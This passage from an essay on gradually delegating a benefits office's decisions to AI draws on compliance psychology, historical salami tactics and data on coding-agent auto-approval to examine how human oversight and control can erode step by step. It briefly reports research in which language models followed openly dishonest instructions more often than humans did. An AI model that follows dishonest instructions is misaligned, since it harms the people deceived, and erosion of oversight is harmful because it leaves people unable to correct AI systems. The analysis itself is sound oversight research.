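*Assessing incrementalism* explains what the power to object involves. Lindblom's mutual adjustment needs many participants with roughly similar resources and access to decisions, who are willing to lose one round because they expect to fight another. Claimants have far fewer resources than ministries and software companies from the start, so the condition of similar resources is never fully met. Whether claimants can expect another round changes over the six steps.

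| Step | Does feedback arrive in time? | Can the office go back? | Who can still object effectively? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI drafts letters | Yes, staff read every letter | Yes, within days | Staff, who can rewrite any letter |
| 2. AI recommends decisions | Yes, if someone counts how often caseworkers disagree and who was right | Yes, while caseworkers still think for themselves | Caseworkers, who can reject any recommendation |
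| 3. AI decides simple claims | Mostly, if people also check a sample | Yes, since caseworkers still decide the harder claims | Claimants, who can appeal to a person |
| 4. AI decides all claims | Partly, through appeals, but not everyone with a good case appeals | Slowly, after hiring and training | Claimants, but caseworkers no longer can |
| 5. AI hears appeals | Poorly, because AI checks AI | With great difficulty, because few people can still judge a claim | Mainly voters and anyone who can afford to go to court |
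| 6. AI proposes the rules | Hardly at all | On paper | The minister, who doesn't read the proposals |

The defence covers the first three steps well. The second step becomes riskier than it looks if caseworkers start accepting every recommendation without thinking, but having them decide a random sample of claims without seeing the recommendation would reveal this.

The defence starts to weaken at the fourth step. The legislature has good evidence that the AI makes fewer errors than the staff, and claimants can still appeal to a person. But the office will now lose its caseworkers' skills, and error rates don't measure that loss. The office may also be approaching the reversibility threshold that Sahoo proposed. The step is still defensible if the office keeps enough people deciding claims that it could reverse the change.

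The defence mostly fails at the fifth step, letting AI hear appeals. This may be no bigger a change than letting AI decide claims, but it makes all the earlier steps harder to correct. Appeals were how people found the mistakes of those steps, and they also gave claimants a way to object and some staff practice in judging claims. An incrementalist therefore has as much reason to refuse this step as someone who distrusts AI.

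The legislature could reply that human appeals had already stopped working. A claimant who has no money and must wait months for a hearing has little power to object either. This is a serious point, but it doesn't justify giving every appeal to AI. If claimants bring 60 appeals a day, human referees could hear six chosen at random and AI could hear the rest, with a right to a human hearing for anyone who loses. That would clear most of the backlog, show how often the AI gets appeals wrong and keep a few referees practiced at hearing appeals. The legislature could also make the power to use AI for appeals expire unless legislators vote to renew it.

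By the sixth step, the office can no longer even tell what a mistake is. It counts decisions as wrong if they break the eligibility rules, but AI now proposes those rules and the minister approves them without reading them. The office could report an error rate of zero while refusing people almost any voter would want to help.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose the legislature had let AI hear appeals while caseworkers still decided the claims. The office would have kept hundreds of people who knew how to judge a claim, and they would have noticed when the AI overturned their decisions for bad reasons. A person would still have looked at each claimant's case, and the legislature could have gone back to human appeals by reassigning some caseworkers.

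## Experiments on how people respond to gradual requests and gradual change

Deciding step by step works only if people notice when things are getting worse and are willing to refuse the next step. Psychologists have studied both since the 1960s, usually by having strangers do small tasks for an hour or less.

### A small request before a large one

The classic experiments are in *Compliance Without Pressure*, which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966. In one, a caller phoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later the caller asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house, going through the cupboards to list every household product. Of the 36 women who had answered the soap questions, 53 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent of another 36 who had received no earlier call. Salespeople call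 this technique getting a foot in the door.

In the other experiment, residents were asked to allow a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Only 17 percent agreed when they had received no earlier request, compared with 76 percent of those who had accepted a tiny sign about safe driving two weeks before. Signing a petition to keep California beautiful raised the figure to nearly half, even though the petition had nothing to do with driving and a different person made the second request.

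Of every hundred women who were first asked the soap questions, 53 agreed to the search. If those questions put nobody off, 31 of the 53 would have refused had they been asked about the search without the earlier questions. Their consent was still valid by most standards, because they knew exactly what the men would do and could say no. But an answer that depends so much on what somebody asked three days before is poor evidence of what the person wants.

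Later studies found much smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis from 1984, put the correlation between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one at 0.17, even under the best conditions. Freedman and Fraser's results correspond to correlations of about 0.3 for the soap questions and 0.6 for the two driving signs. A correlation of 0.17 is roughly the difference between 42 percent of people agreeing without the small request and 58 percent agreeing after it. In that case, about three in ten of those who agreed after the small request would have refused without it. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes attempts to repeat the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

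The effect also seems to depend on asking people to do something helpful. The 1984 analysis found that the topic had to be a good cause. Ferguson (2024) combined 217 results from 31,242 people and found that one good act reliably led to another only in foot-in-the-door studies that asked for this kind of help. The technique may therefore do little for a company selling software upgrades, but it might do more for a minister who asks for help with a backlog that leaves people without money. Ferguson also found that people were somewhat more willing to do something bad after doing something good, so officials who have run a careful AI trial might feel entitled to be less careful with the next step.

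Who makes a follow-up request, and when, affects whether people agree to it. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had either the same person or someone new make a second, larger request, either immediately or two days later. The small first request made people more likely to agree to the larger one, except when the same person asked immediately, which made them less likely to agree. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, explains such results by several processes that can work against each other, such as the desire to be consistent and resistance to being pushed. In the imagined benefits office, years pass between steps and a different person usually proposes each one, so nobody is likely to feel pushed.

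Starting with the largest request can also make people more likely to agree to a smaller one. In a 1975 experiment by Robert Cialdini and colleagues, 17 percent of students agreed when asked only to take young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon. Among students who had first refused to work with young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years, 50 percent agreed to the zoo trip. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a repeat of the experiment with 410 people in Cologne that found almost the same pattern. A vote on the whole six-step office would therefore not be a neutral way to find out what legislators want, because a government could lose that vote and then win more support for the first three steps than if it had proposed only those.

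### Milgram's thirty switches

In 1961 and 1962, Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, sat volunteers in front of a machine with 30 switches. An experimenter told them to give a man in the next room an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The first shock was 15 volts, and each later one was 15 volts stronger, up to 450. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers heard him cry out and demand to be released. In the baseline version, 25 of 40 people continued to 450 volts.

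Burger (2011), in *Alive and well after all these years*, thinks the small increments in voltage helped make the volunteers in Milgram's experiments obey. He guesses that few people, if any, would have pressed the 450-volt switch first. Each press made the next one easier, partly because people came to see themselves as people who follow these instructions. Burger also lists other causes: the experimenter accepted responsibility, the volunteers had never been in such a situation, and the brisk pace left them hardly any time to think.

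The switches were evenly spaced, but people were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the man first demanded to be let out. In another version of the experiment, 79 percent of those who continued past that point went on to the end. This suggests that people can stop a gradual series if something in it changes visibly, and that few will stop later if they don't stop then. For the benefits office, the equivalent moment would be when human appeals end.

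Milgram's experiments don't show that the gradual increase caused the obedience, because he never ordered anyone to start with a strong shock. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of his 23 conditions and found that 44 percent of people overall reached 450 volts. In one condition, volunteers had the same switches but chose the strength of each shock themselves, and only one in 40 reached 450 volts. So hardly anyone went all the way up in small steps unless somebody urged them on.

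Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb, psychologists in Poland, later made the missing comparison by asking some people to give a severe shock straight away. Grzyb and Doliński (2017) cite that test in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* when they say that nobody has demonstrated the foot-in-the-door explanation of Milgram's results. They and Burger stop at 150 volts for ethical reasons, so Burger's guess about 450 volts has not been tested. Obedience up to 150 volts is still high. In the 2017 experiment, 35 of 40 people pressed all ten switches.

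A different explanation is that people dread confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, report a comparison of Milgram's conditions in which an average of 55 percent of people went to the end if stopping meant openly defying the experimenter, but only 11 percent if it didn't. Simmons says that silence counts as consent only if the consequences of dissent aren't too bad for the dissenter, and many people seem to have found even an awkward moment with a stranger too bad. A caseworker who objects to a minister's plan risks considerably more than awkwardness.

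In one of Milgram's less famous conditions, the man agreed to take part only if he could leave whenever he wanted, and the volunteer heard him say so. When he later demanded to leave, 16 of 40 volunteers still continued to 450 volts, compared with 25 in the baseline version. But Haslam and colleagues do not count this condition among the eight factors that reliably affected obedience. The man had a right to withdraw, but he was strapped in and could not leave unless someone else let him.

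*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique from July 2026, accepts that Milgram's experiments show the influence of a situation, but argues that he reported them selectively and that people then read them as a verdict on human nature. They are the best-known experiments with small steps, but they are limited as evidence about gradual delegation because they also involved an insistent authority, a strange setting and rushed volunteers, and the authority seems to have mattered more than the steps.

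### Changes that people fail to notice

Lindblom relied on watchdogs to spot the damage that small changes might do. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman tested people in that role in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009). In four laboratory studies, volunteers had to catch others who cheated, for example by exaggerating how much money was in a jar. The volunteers let more exaggeration pass when it grew a little each round than when it appeared all at once. Gino and Bazerman attributed the difference at least partly to volunteers failing to notice the gradual change. That would make the effect more serious for consent than the foot-in-the-door effect, because people can't agree to a change they haven't noticed, whereas the women in Palo Alto knew what they were agreeing to.

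This finding needs independent support. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four papers other than the 2009 one. She denies committing misconduct.

*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) found that people don't always slide into misconduct gradually. In four studies, volunteers played a game in which they could bribe an official. They were more likely to pay a serious bribe if they got the opportunity straight away than if they had paid a smaller one first, although the rewards were the same. One possible reason is that a series of small bribes makes people face what they are doing several times. Gradual steps may therefore make an observer less attentive but give the person taking them more chances to stop.

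Frogs try to escape from slowly heated water, contrary to a story people often use to warn about gradual change. In the story, a frog jumps out of boiling water but stays in cold water that is slowly heated until it dies. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a frog stayed in the warming water if he had removed its brain, while an intact one tried to escape. The American zoologist Victor Hutchison, who studied how reptiles and amphibians cope with heat, likewise said that a frog becomes more and more active as the water warms and gets out if it can. A frog dropped into boiling water would probably be too badly hurt to jump.

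People may stop mentioning a gradual change that still bothers them. Frances Moore and colleagues analysed more than two billion Twitter posts in *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change* (2019). People soon stopped remarking on unusual temperatures that kept recurring, and their idea of normal weather seemed to come from the previous two to eight years. Yet their posts still became gloomier in such weather. Similarly, if an office hears fewer complaints about its automated decisions each year, its claimants may still mind the decisions but have stopped complaining.

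Other experiments show people becoming more sensitive to something as it gets rarer. David Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For some of them, the share of blue dots gradually fell from 50 percent to 6 percent. These people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them and paid them to be consistent. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were ethical.

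Levari's result is somewhat encouraging for oversight. If AI makes fewer serious mistakes over time, the people who check it may start to object to minor ones instead of relaxing. But the same effect could hide a loss of control. Suppose caseworkers once thought carefully about half the claims and now think carefully about only 6 in every 100. They might begin to count a quick look and a signature as a human decision, just as people came to count purple dots as blue. Levari and colleagues didn't test this, but it would explain how an office could sincerely report that people are still in charge. To guard against it, the office could write down what counts as a human decision before it delegates anything, and keep some early examples to compare with later ones.

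How an office reports a change could also help. *Binary Climate Data Visuals Amplify Perceived Impact of Climate Change* (Liu et al., 2025) found that people thought climate change had a greater impact when a chart showed whether a lake froze each winter than when it showed rising temperatures. Similarly, a yearly report could give the percentage of claims that AI decides and state whether a claimant can still speak to a person with the power to change the decision.

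### Why some slopes sound more convincing than others

If people often miss gradual changes, warnings about them could be useful, but only if people believe the right ones. In three experiments reported in *The Psychological Mechanism of the Slippery Slope Argument* (2011), Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford found that people judged a slippery-slope argument stronger when the first case and the feared one seemed alike. Their explanation is that accepting a new case into a category changes where people think the category ends. Someone who agrees that a slightly complicated claim is "simple" will find it easier to call the next one simple too.

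People who find these arguments persuasive have some reason to, because similarity between steps does make a further step more likely, at least where officials work from precedents. But similarity is a poor guide to other kinds of slope, such as those where one step makes a very different one cheaper. People who judge by similarity will worry too little about those, and perhaps too much about two uses of AI that look almost identical but that a law or a budget firmly separates.

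### Handing decisions to AI in the laboratory

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey also tested what makes people willing to let a program decide. They asked volunteers to forecast students' test scores and let them use a statistical model that was imperfect but better than most people. Many more volunteers chose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment they were allowed made little difference.

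This could be good, since a small concession helped people accept a tool that made them more accurate. But their acceptance is weak evidence that the control they kept was worth anything. In the benefits office, caseworkers accept AI recommendations at the second step partly because they can reject them. The experiment suggests that many would still accept the arrangement if the office later let them reject only one recommendation in fifty.

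Delegation can also change what people are willing to have done for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about three-quarters when they gave a program exact rules for reporting them. In another version, people only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit, and over 84 percent cheated.

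A person who sets the dial to profit gets false reports without asking for them. It is hard to say whether they consented to the lies, but they can't claim innocence, because they could have chosen accuracy and instead chose a goal that plainly encouraged lying. The goal's vagueness was probably part of its appeal. A minister could likewise tell a system to reduce the backlog and later say that nobody had approved wrongful refusals. Loose wording therefore shouldn't excuse the person who delegates, and an office that wants to know what it has permitted should have to spell out the rules.

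Köbis and colleagues also found that the language models they tested obeyed openly dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. Newer models may behave differently, and the researchers found that explicitly prohibiting cheating helped. Still, the result supports Kulveit and colleagues' point about implicit influence, at least for offices that don't build refusal into the system.

None of these experiments compared people offered delegation in stages with people offered the same delegation all at once. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, list the effect of delegation on honesty and cooperation as an open question and propose repeated experiments with people and AI. One such experiment could ask volunteers to run a simulated office. The first group would decide about all six steps together, the second would decide about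 one step at a time, and the third would also decide about one step at a time but would see the whole series first. If the second group delegated more than the third, that would suggest they hadn't understood where the steps led. If the second and third groups delegated equally, and both delegated more than the first, knowing where the steps led would not be enough to protect people.

### From volunteers to institutions

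Even a large effect in such an experiment wouldn't show that people's consent to AI is invalid. Everyone's choices depend partly on how a question is worded, and if that made consent invalid, hardly any consent would be valid. Experiments are more useful for finding out which features of a decision make a yes less reliable. People may agree because they didn't notice a change, which means they were less informed, or because they feared confrontation, which makes their choice less voluntary. Experiments can also test remedies, such as a written comparison with the starting point or time to think before answering. But an hour in a laboratory is too short for habits to form, so studying habits requires records of actual use.

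Institutions also have protections that a volunteer lacks. The people checking estimates in Gino and Bazerman's studies relied largely on their impressions, but an office can look up how it worked ten years ago. Even if the office doesn't look, an opposition party or a journalist has reason to, because exposing a bad change can win votes or provide a story. Milgram's results suggest that such opposition can be powerful. When two other people, who were secretly working with him, openly refused to continue, only 4 of 40 volunteers went to 450 volts. Burger, however, found no significant effect when one person quietly dropped out at 90 volts. A lone official who resigns without explanation may have equally little influence.

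In other ways, institutions may do worse, because they divide up responsibility. In one version of Milgram's experiment, the volunteer only read out the questions while somebody else pressed the shock switches, and 37 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. Staff also leave, and their successors may see the current arrangements as normal. But a new head of claims never agreed to the earlier steps and so feels no need to be consistent with them, which should weaken the foot-in-the-door effect.

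Voters can remove a government that has delegated too much, whereas Milgram's volunteers had no power to remove him. Whether voters do so depends on what they compare the present with. If people's sense of normal government changes as fast as their sense of normal weather, within about two elections most voters will be comparing an automated government office with one that was already largely automated.

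## Historical cases: power taken through a series of small concessions

Hungary's democratic parties had more than three years to notice where their concessions were leading, compared with less than an hour for Milgram's volunteers. In November 1945, 57 percent of Hungarian voters chose the Smallholders, a moderate party of the right, and 17 percent chose the Communists. By 1949 the Communists ruled alone. Their leader, Mátyás Rákosi, credited "salami tactics", and people still use the phrase for making a series of small demands to get what others would refuse to give all at once.

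### Hungary, 1945 to 1949

The Soviet army occupied Hungary throughout these years. Rákosi later explained in a party journal how the Communists had used their position, and TIME reported the article in 1952. He advised joining a coalition, keeping the other parties "perplexed and hesitating", and demanding "a little more each day".

His one exception was the Interior Ministry and its secret police, which the Communists insisted on having from the start and refused to share.

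Hungary's Communists took control of the economy in stages. Three weeks after the election, they proposed a Supreme Economic Council whose decrees would bind every ministry. The Smallholders protested but gave in under pressure from Marshal Voroshilov, the Soviet head of the Allied commission that oversaw Hungary, according to *The Economic Policy of the Hungarian Communist Party between 1945 and 1946* (Hollósi, 2020). Only one of the council's three original members was a Smallholder. In February 1946, Communist leaders toured the country presenting their own economic programme as the government's. The Smallholder prime minister, Ferenc Nagy, objected that the coalition had never agreed to it. The Communists then formed a bloc with other left-wing parties, blamed the Smallholders for the state of the economy, and within weeks won most of their demands, though they dropped a 50 percent tax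 on business income and the nationalisation of the National Bank.

By Rákosi's account, the Communists first asked only for state control of the other banks, and later for the nationalisation of just three big ones. In industry they began with state management of the mines, extended it to the largest machinery plants and finally moved to nationalisation.

The Communists also removed their opponents in stages. Kenez (2022), in *Before the Uprising*, regards February 1947 as decisive. The Communists accused Béla Kovács, a leading Smallholder, of conspiracy. Parliament refused to lift his immunity, but the Soviet authorities arrested him anyway. Under pressure, the Smallholders expelled 32 of their own deputies. In June the Communists accused Nagy, who had been on holiday in Switzerland, of joining the conspiracy and forced him to resign. In March 1948 they absorbed the Social Democrats, whose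 more independent leaders they had already driven out.

The government moved against the churches last. It took over the publication of textbooks, then made religious lessons voluntary, then nationalised the church schools. In December 1948 the authorities arrested Cardinal József Mindszenty, the head of the Catholic Church in Hungary. In the election of May 1949, voters could only accept or reject a single list of candidates.

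Refusing earlier might not have saved the Smallholders. Mindszenty refused every compromise and also lost, and Kovács went to prison even though parliament refused to hand him over. Rákosi wrote that "no open armed revolt was possible" while Soviet troops were in the country. These concessions are poor examples of free consent because, by Simmons's test, silence isn't consent when dissent can lead to prison and torture.

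The Communists also hid where the steps were leading. Rákosi admitted that they discussed their final aim, the dictatorship of the proletariat, only in small circles, because it would have alarmed their coalition partners. So even without the army, a Smallholder minister who accepted state control of the banks would not have been consenting to one-party rule.

### How much of it was planned

Rákosi was boasting, and Kenez thinks he claimed too much credit. In Kenez's view, the Communists had no careful plan for removing their opponents. They became bolder as the Cold War developed and as Moscow allowed, encouraged and finally ordered them to. When the French and Italian Communists lost their places in government in 1947, for example, Stalin had less reason to worry about Western protests over Hungary. Events in Hungary also resembled those in the other countries that Soviet forces occupied,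 which suggests the Soviet army mattered more than Rákosi's tactics.

Hollósi cites contrary evidence from Ernő Gerő, whom many considered the second most important Hungarian Communist. Gerő recalled that the party had wanted a socialist revolution from the beginning, and that only the timing depended on circumstances. He may have made the past look tidier than it was, as Rákosi did. But his account is compatible with Kenez's if the Communists had a goal from the start and improvised the steps toward it.

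The people making the concessions didn't know how events would turn out. Kenez points out that what now look like turning points seemed to them like one crisis after another. Nagy kept giving way in the hope of preserving some democracy. This was not obviously foolish at the time, because most observers expected the Soviet troops to leave.

### Why it can make sense to give way

Thomas Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment* (1966) that a child must have invented salami tactics. When the child is told not to go in the water, he sits on the bank and dips his feet in. Then he stands up, then he wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. To stop him at any step, they would have had to make a scene over a few centimetres of water.

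Schelling, an American economist who studied conflict, thought states face the same difficulty. No government goes to war because a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, so every commitment has a threshold below which it doesn't apply. Usually nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. A rival can test the threshold with a small violation and call it an accident if anyone objects. If nobody objects, the violation becomes a precedent.

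The tactic can fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had used it in Cuba for a long time before the missile crisis of 1962, apparently without realising how little more the United States would tolerate. He suggested that a country that can't defend every detail of a commitment might do well to be "occasionally unreasonable", so that nobody can be sure which small violation it will punish.

He also described landlords who want to get rid of a tenant. They usually turn off the water and electricity, rather than throw the tenant out, and wait for the tenant to leave "voluntarily", though the tenant has little real choice. A benefits office could put similar pressure on its claimants by letting the wait for a human caseworker grow.

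James Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) shows that giving way can be rational even for someone who knows exactly where it leads, though parents and governments might do so because they don't think ahead. In Fearon's model, two states share a territory. Every year the stronger bargainer announces a new division, and the other state either accepts it or goes to war, with the winner keeping all the territory for good. In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals the share of the territory it held before the latest demand, so each concession makes it less likely to win a war the following year.

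Let s be the share that the second state holds now and c its cost of fighting. Let δ be the value it puts on next year compared with this year, so that holding the whole territory for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ). Fighting now is then worth

s/(1 − δ) − c

If it gives way and keeps a smaller share, s′, it enjoys s′ this year and can still fight next year with worse odds. That is worth

s′ + δ × (s′/(1 − δ) − c) = s′/(1 − δ) − δc

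By giving way, the state loses some territory and some strength but puts off the cost of a war for a year. The two values are equal when the slice it gives up is

s − s′ = c × (1 − δ)²

Suppose the second state holds half the territory, δ is 0.9 and a war costs as much as two years of owning everything (c = 2). Fighting is worth 0.5/0.1 − 2 = 3.0. If the first state demands 10 percentage points, accepting is worth only 2.2, so the second state fights. If the first state demands 2 points, accepting is worth 3.0, the same as fighting, so the second state gains nothing from a war. The same is true each year the first state demands another 2 points, and after five years the second state has lost the 10 points it would have fought for. After 15 years it holds 20 percent, and a war is worth 0.2/0.1 − 2 = 0. The first state can then take the rest all at once.

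Discounted to the first year, everything the second state enjoys as it loses power is worth 3.0, the same as fighting at the start. Quinn's self-torturer gets $10,000 for each turn of the dial, whereas this state gets only another year without a war. It chose every step knowing the outcome, but only because someone would otherwise have made it fight. A series of rational, well-informed acceptances is therefore not enough for consent.

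The shift in power makes the second state's loss slower but complete. If territory added nothing to military strength, the first state in this example would take 20 points immediately and then stop. Because territory does add strength, the second state resists large demands more stubbornly, but the demands never stop.

Fearon's result holds only if neither side likes taking risks, the territory can be divided into slices as thin as necessary, and the odds of winning a war change smoothly as territory changes hands. If one slice includes a river crossing or a mountain range that suddenly makes the first state much stronger, the second may prefer to fight rather than give it up. Both might be better off if the first state could promise not to exploit its new position, but it can't make that promise believable.

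Whether the concessions stop depends on how much each one strengthens the state that receives it. If each percentage point of territory added only half a point to the chance of winning, the concessions in this example would level off with the weaker state still holding about 10 percent of the territory. If it added more than one point, the weaker state would lose everything or nearly everything.

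Demands can also grow when giving way doesn't weaken anybody. Gieczewski (2023), in *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship*, considers cases such as an employer who doesn't know how good a worker's other options are. Jean Tirole had proved that the employer should choose one demand and keep to it, even though a worker who accepts a hard bargain seems to reveal that an even harder one would work. Gieczewski shows that this can change if the worker's willingness to stay varies slightly from day to day in ways the employer can't see. A tiny extra demand then drives the worker away only if the worker was already close to leaving and is also having a bad day. The employer therefore risks very little by asking for a bit more, and may keep doing so until the worker quits. A software supplier could raise its prices for a similar reason, without any plan to make its customers dependent.

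### When the tactic is attractive

Political scientists long used the phrase "salami tactics" loosely. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, defines it as repeatedly imposing small changes on a rival without its prior consent, each too minor to provoke serious retaliation. He uses a model to identify five conditions that make the tactic attractive, and illustrates them with the American acquisition of Florida from Spain.

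President Madison sent agents to encourage revolts in Spanish territory, then used the disorder as a reason to annex the area around Baton Rouge in 1810. American forces took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized nearly all the remaining Spanish forts in Florida. President Monroe claimed that Jackson had exceeded his orders, but his government used the seizures to press Spain, which agreed to give up Florida in 1819.

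The table sets this case beside an imagined company that supplies AI to the benefits office.

| The tactic is attractive when | Spain and Florida | A supplier and the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting back is costly | A war could have cost Spain the rest of its American empire | Leaving the contract would cost money and delay claims |
| The change is hard to reverse | By 1818 Spain had one fort left in Florida | The experienced caseworkers have gone |
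| The step itself is cheap | The United States relied mostly on agents, rebels and militias | The supplier adds a function to software the office already uses |
| The other side can be reassured | Presidents blamed individuals and offered a firm border | The supplier points out that officials remain responsible |
| More gains are likely to follow | The United States later took everything from Texas to California | Each function makes the next one easier to sell |

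The close fit in the right-hand column is weak evidence of salami tactics, because the conditions describe when somebody could get away with them, and many honest suppliers would meet those conditions. The supplier also can't do what Madison did, because it needs the office to sign a contract. By Maass's definition, a step that the office freely approves isn't part of salami tactics.

Maass says he chose his two cases because they fit the model closely, so they show how the tactic works but not how often it succeeds. His other case is Russia's seizure of territory in Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. In February 2022, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which led to the kind of heavy losses that salami tactics are meant to avoid.

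### Legal steps, and voters who reversed them

Hungary later went through another series of steps, this time without a foreign army. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. It restricted the constitutional court's powers, lowered the retirement age for judges, adopted a new constitution and redrew the constituencies. Voters re-elected it in 2014, 2018 and 2022.

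Orbán could claim collective consent as Rákosi never could, because millions of people freely voted for him and kept doing so. But his party had written the electoral rules for the later votes. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) describes how, after four election cycles, the courts and media had been reshaped and public institutions compromised. Each later victory was therefore weaker evidence of what voters would have chosen under the original rules. Even in 2010, people who voted for a change of government had not necessarily agreed to a new constitution.

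Voters removed Orbán in April 2026. *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026), a report from the Polish research institute PISM, puts turnout at a record 79.5 percent and the vote share of Péter Magyar's Tisza party at 53 percent. Tisza won 71 percent of the seats, helped by the same electoral system that had enlarged Orbán's majorities. Orbán conceded defeat. His government had weakened the checks on its power for 16 years, but it had never taken away voters' ability to remove it.

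Undoing the steps is harder than winning the election. Scheppele points out that Orbán's appointees still hold posts from which they can block changes, and that a new leader has no replacement judiciary ready. Magyar also has the power Orbán had to rewrite the constitution. In June his government limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit applies retroactively, so in practice it stops Orbán from returning as prime minister, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis from a research centre in Warsaw. The rule binds Magyar too, but excluding the government's main rival is a delicate way to begin restoring the rule of law. Szijarto (2026), in *Will Hungary's Liberation From Orbán Lead to Lasting Democratization?*, asks whether Magyar can restrain his own supermajority.

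Reversals like this are common. V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy around the world, found that in 46 percent of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, democracy broke down but the country then reversed course, usually within a few years. Kaufman (2025) adds that many other declines never reach an outright loss of democracy. But a reversal may not last. Scheppele cites research that found that about 90 percent of the democracies that recovered from such a capture in the last thirty years had another autocratic episode within five years.

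These counts are a much better guide than the stories above to how often small steps end in a complete takeover. Hungary after 1945 proves that a party with a clear majority can lose all its power in stages, but not that this is likely, because people mostly remember the series that succeeded. Rákosi had a reason to write about his method, while a politician whose opponents firmly refused his third small demand probably wouldn't. A few cases also can't separate the effect of small steps from that of an army, a weak opponent or a favorable electoral system. Even V-Dem's counts only cover governments that gather power, and nobody has yet compiled similar figures for institutions that delegate to AI.

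Britain's membership of the European Union is a closer match for delegation, because Britain joined voluntarily. From 1973, successive British governments and parliaments transferred powers to European institutions, including the power to make trade deals. The public voted to leave in 2016, and Britain left in 2020. The government had to recruit trade negotiators because it had hardly needed any for more than 40 years. Britain was able to leave partly because the treaties gave members a right to do so and partly because it still had a working government of its own to take the powers back.

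### Delegation without anyone slicing

Rákosi knew where he wanted to end up, but nobody in the benefits office needs such a goal. The team manager who approved the first step only wanted letters to go out on time. Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as a process in which people can lose their influence without anyone planning it.

If Kenez is right, though, the Hungarian Communists didn't have much of a plan either. Small gains can add up as long as somebody benefits from each one and takes the next opportunity. Many people are in that position when work is delegated to AI. A supplier earns more from each function it adds, and a minister gets credit for a shorter queue. Neither has to want an office without staff, and they need to agree only on the next step.

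The comparison is weakest on the use of force. No one will arrest the head of claims for refusing a new AI tool, and the tool may well help claimants, so consent to each step is far more genuine than the Smallholders' was. Competition and budget cuts can put officials under pressure, but having to explain a backlog is much less serious for a minister than risking prison.

A process that nobody is directing is harder to resist in one respect, because there is nobody to threaten. The United States could threaten the Soviet government over Cuba. If a thousand offices are each taking a sensible step, nobody can call off the whole process, and following Schelling's advice to be occasionally unreasonable would only punish a few offices at random. A limit that people set in advance could still work, because it doesn't depend on identifying who is responsible.

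Fearon's model also applies when no one is trying to take power, as long as each step makes the next one harder to refuse. Some delegations, such as having AI draft every letter the office sends, don't make it harder for the legislature to refuse automated appeals. Letting AI decide every claim does, and letting it hear the appeals as well is like giving up the river crossing in Fearon's model.

For the same reason, the number of tasks people have handed over is a poor measure of how much control they have lost. Rákosi was willing to wait years for the banks, but he wanted the police on the first day, because whoever controlled the police could decide what happened to people who refused. The benefits office could hand over a dozen minor tasks and still give up less control than it does by ending human appeals.

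## Records of AI use: how delegation grows in practice

Most records of AI use do little more than count tasks, which may be a poor way to measure lost control. The most detailed records come from programmers, because their software logs which actions they approve and when they step in.

### Letting a coding agent work unattended

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sells a programming tool called Claude Code. It is an agent, meaning it can take actions such as editing files and running programs. Unless users change the settings, it asks them to approve every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used the tool fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of their sessions. The share rose gradually with experience, to over 40 percent among people with 750 sessions behind them.

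Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often than new users did, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

One reading is that oversight fades. After approving hundreds of harmless actions, people stop reading the requests and then switch them off. The other is that oversight becomes better targeted. People who let the tool run have to watch it and step in when it goes wrong, while those who approve every action have little need to interrupt because they can say no beforehand. Anthropic leans towards the second reading and advises governments not to require approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in that advice, but the increase in interruptions is evidence for the second reading, since people who had stopped paying attention would hardly interrupt more.

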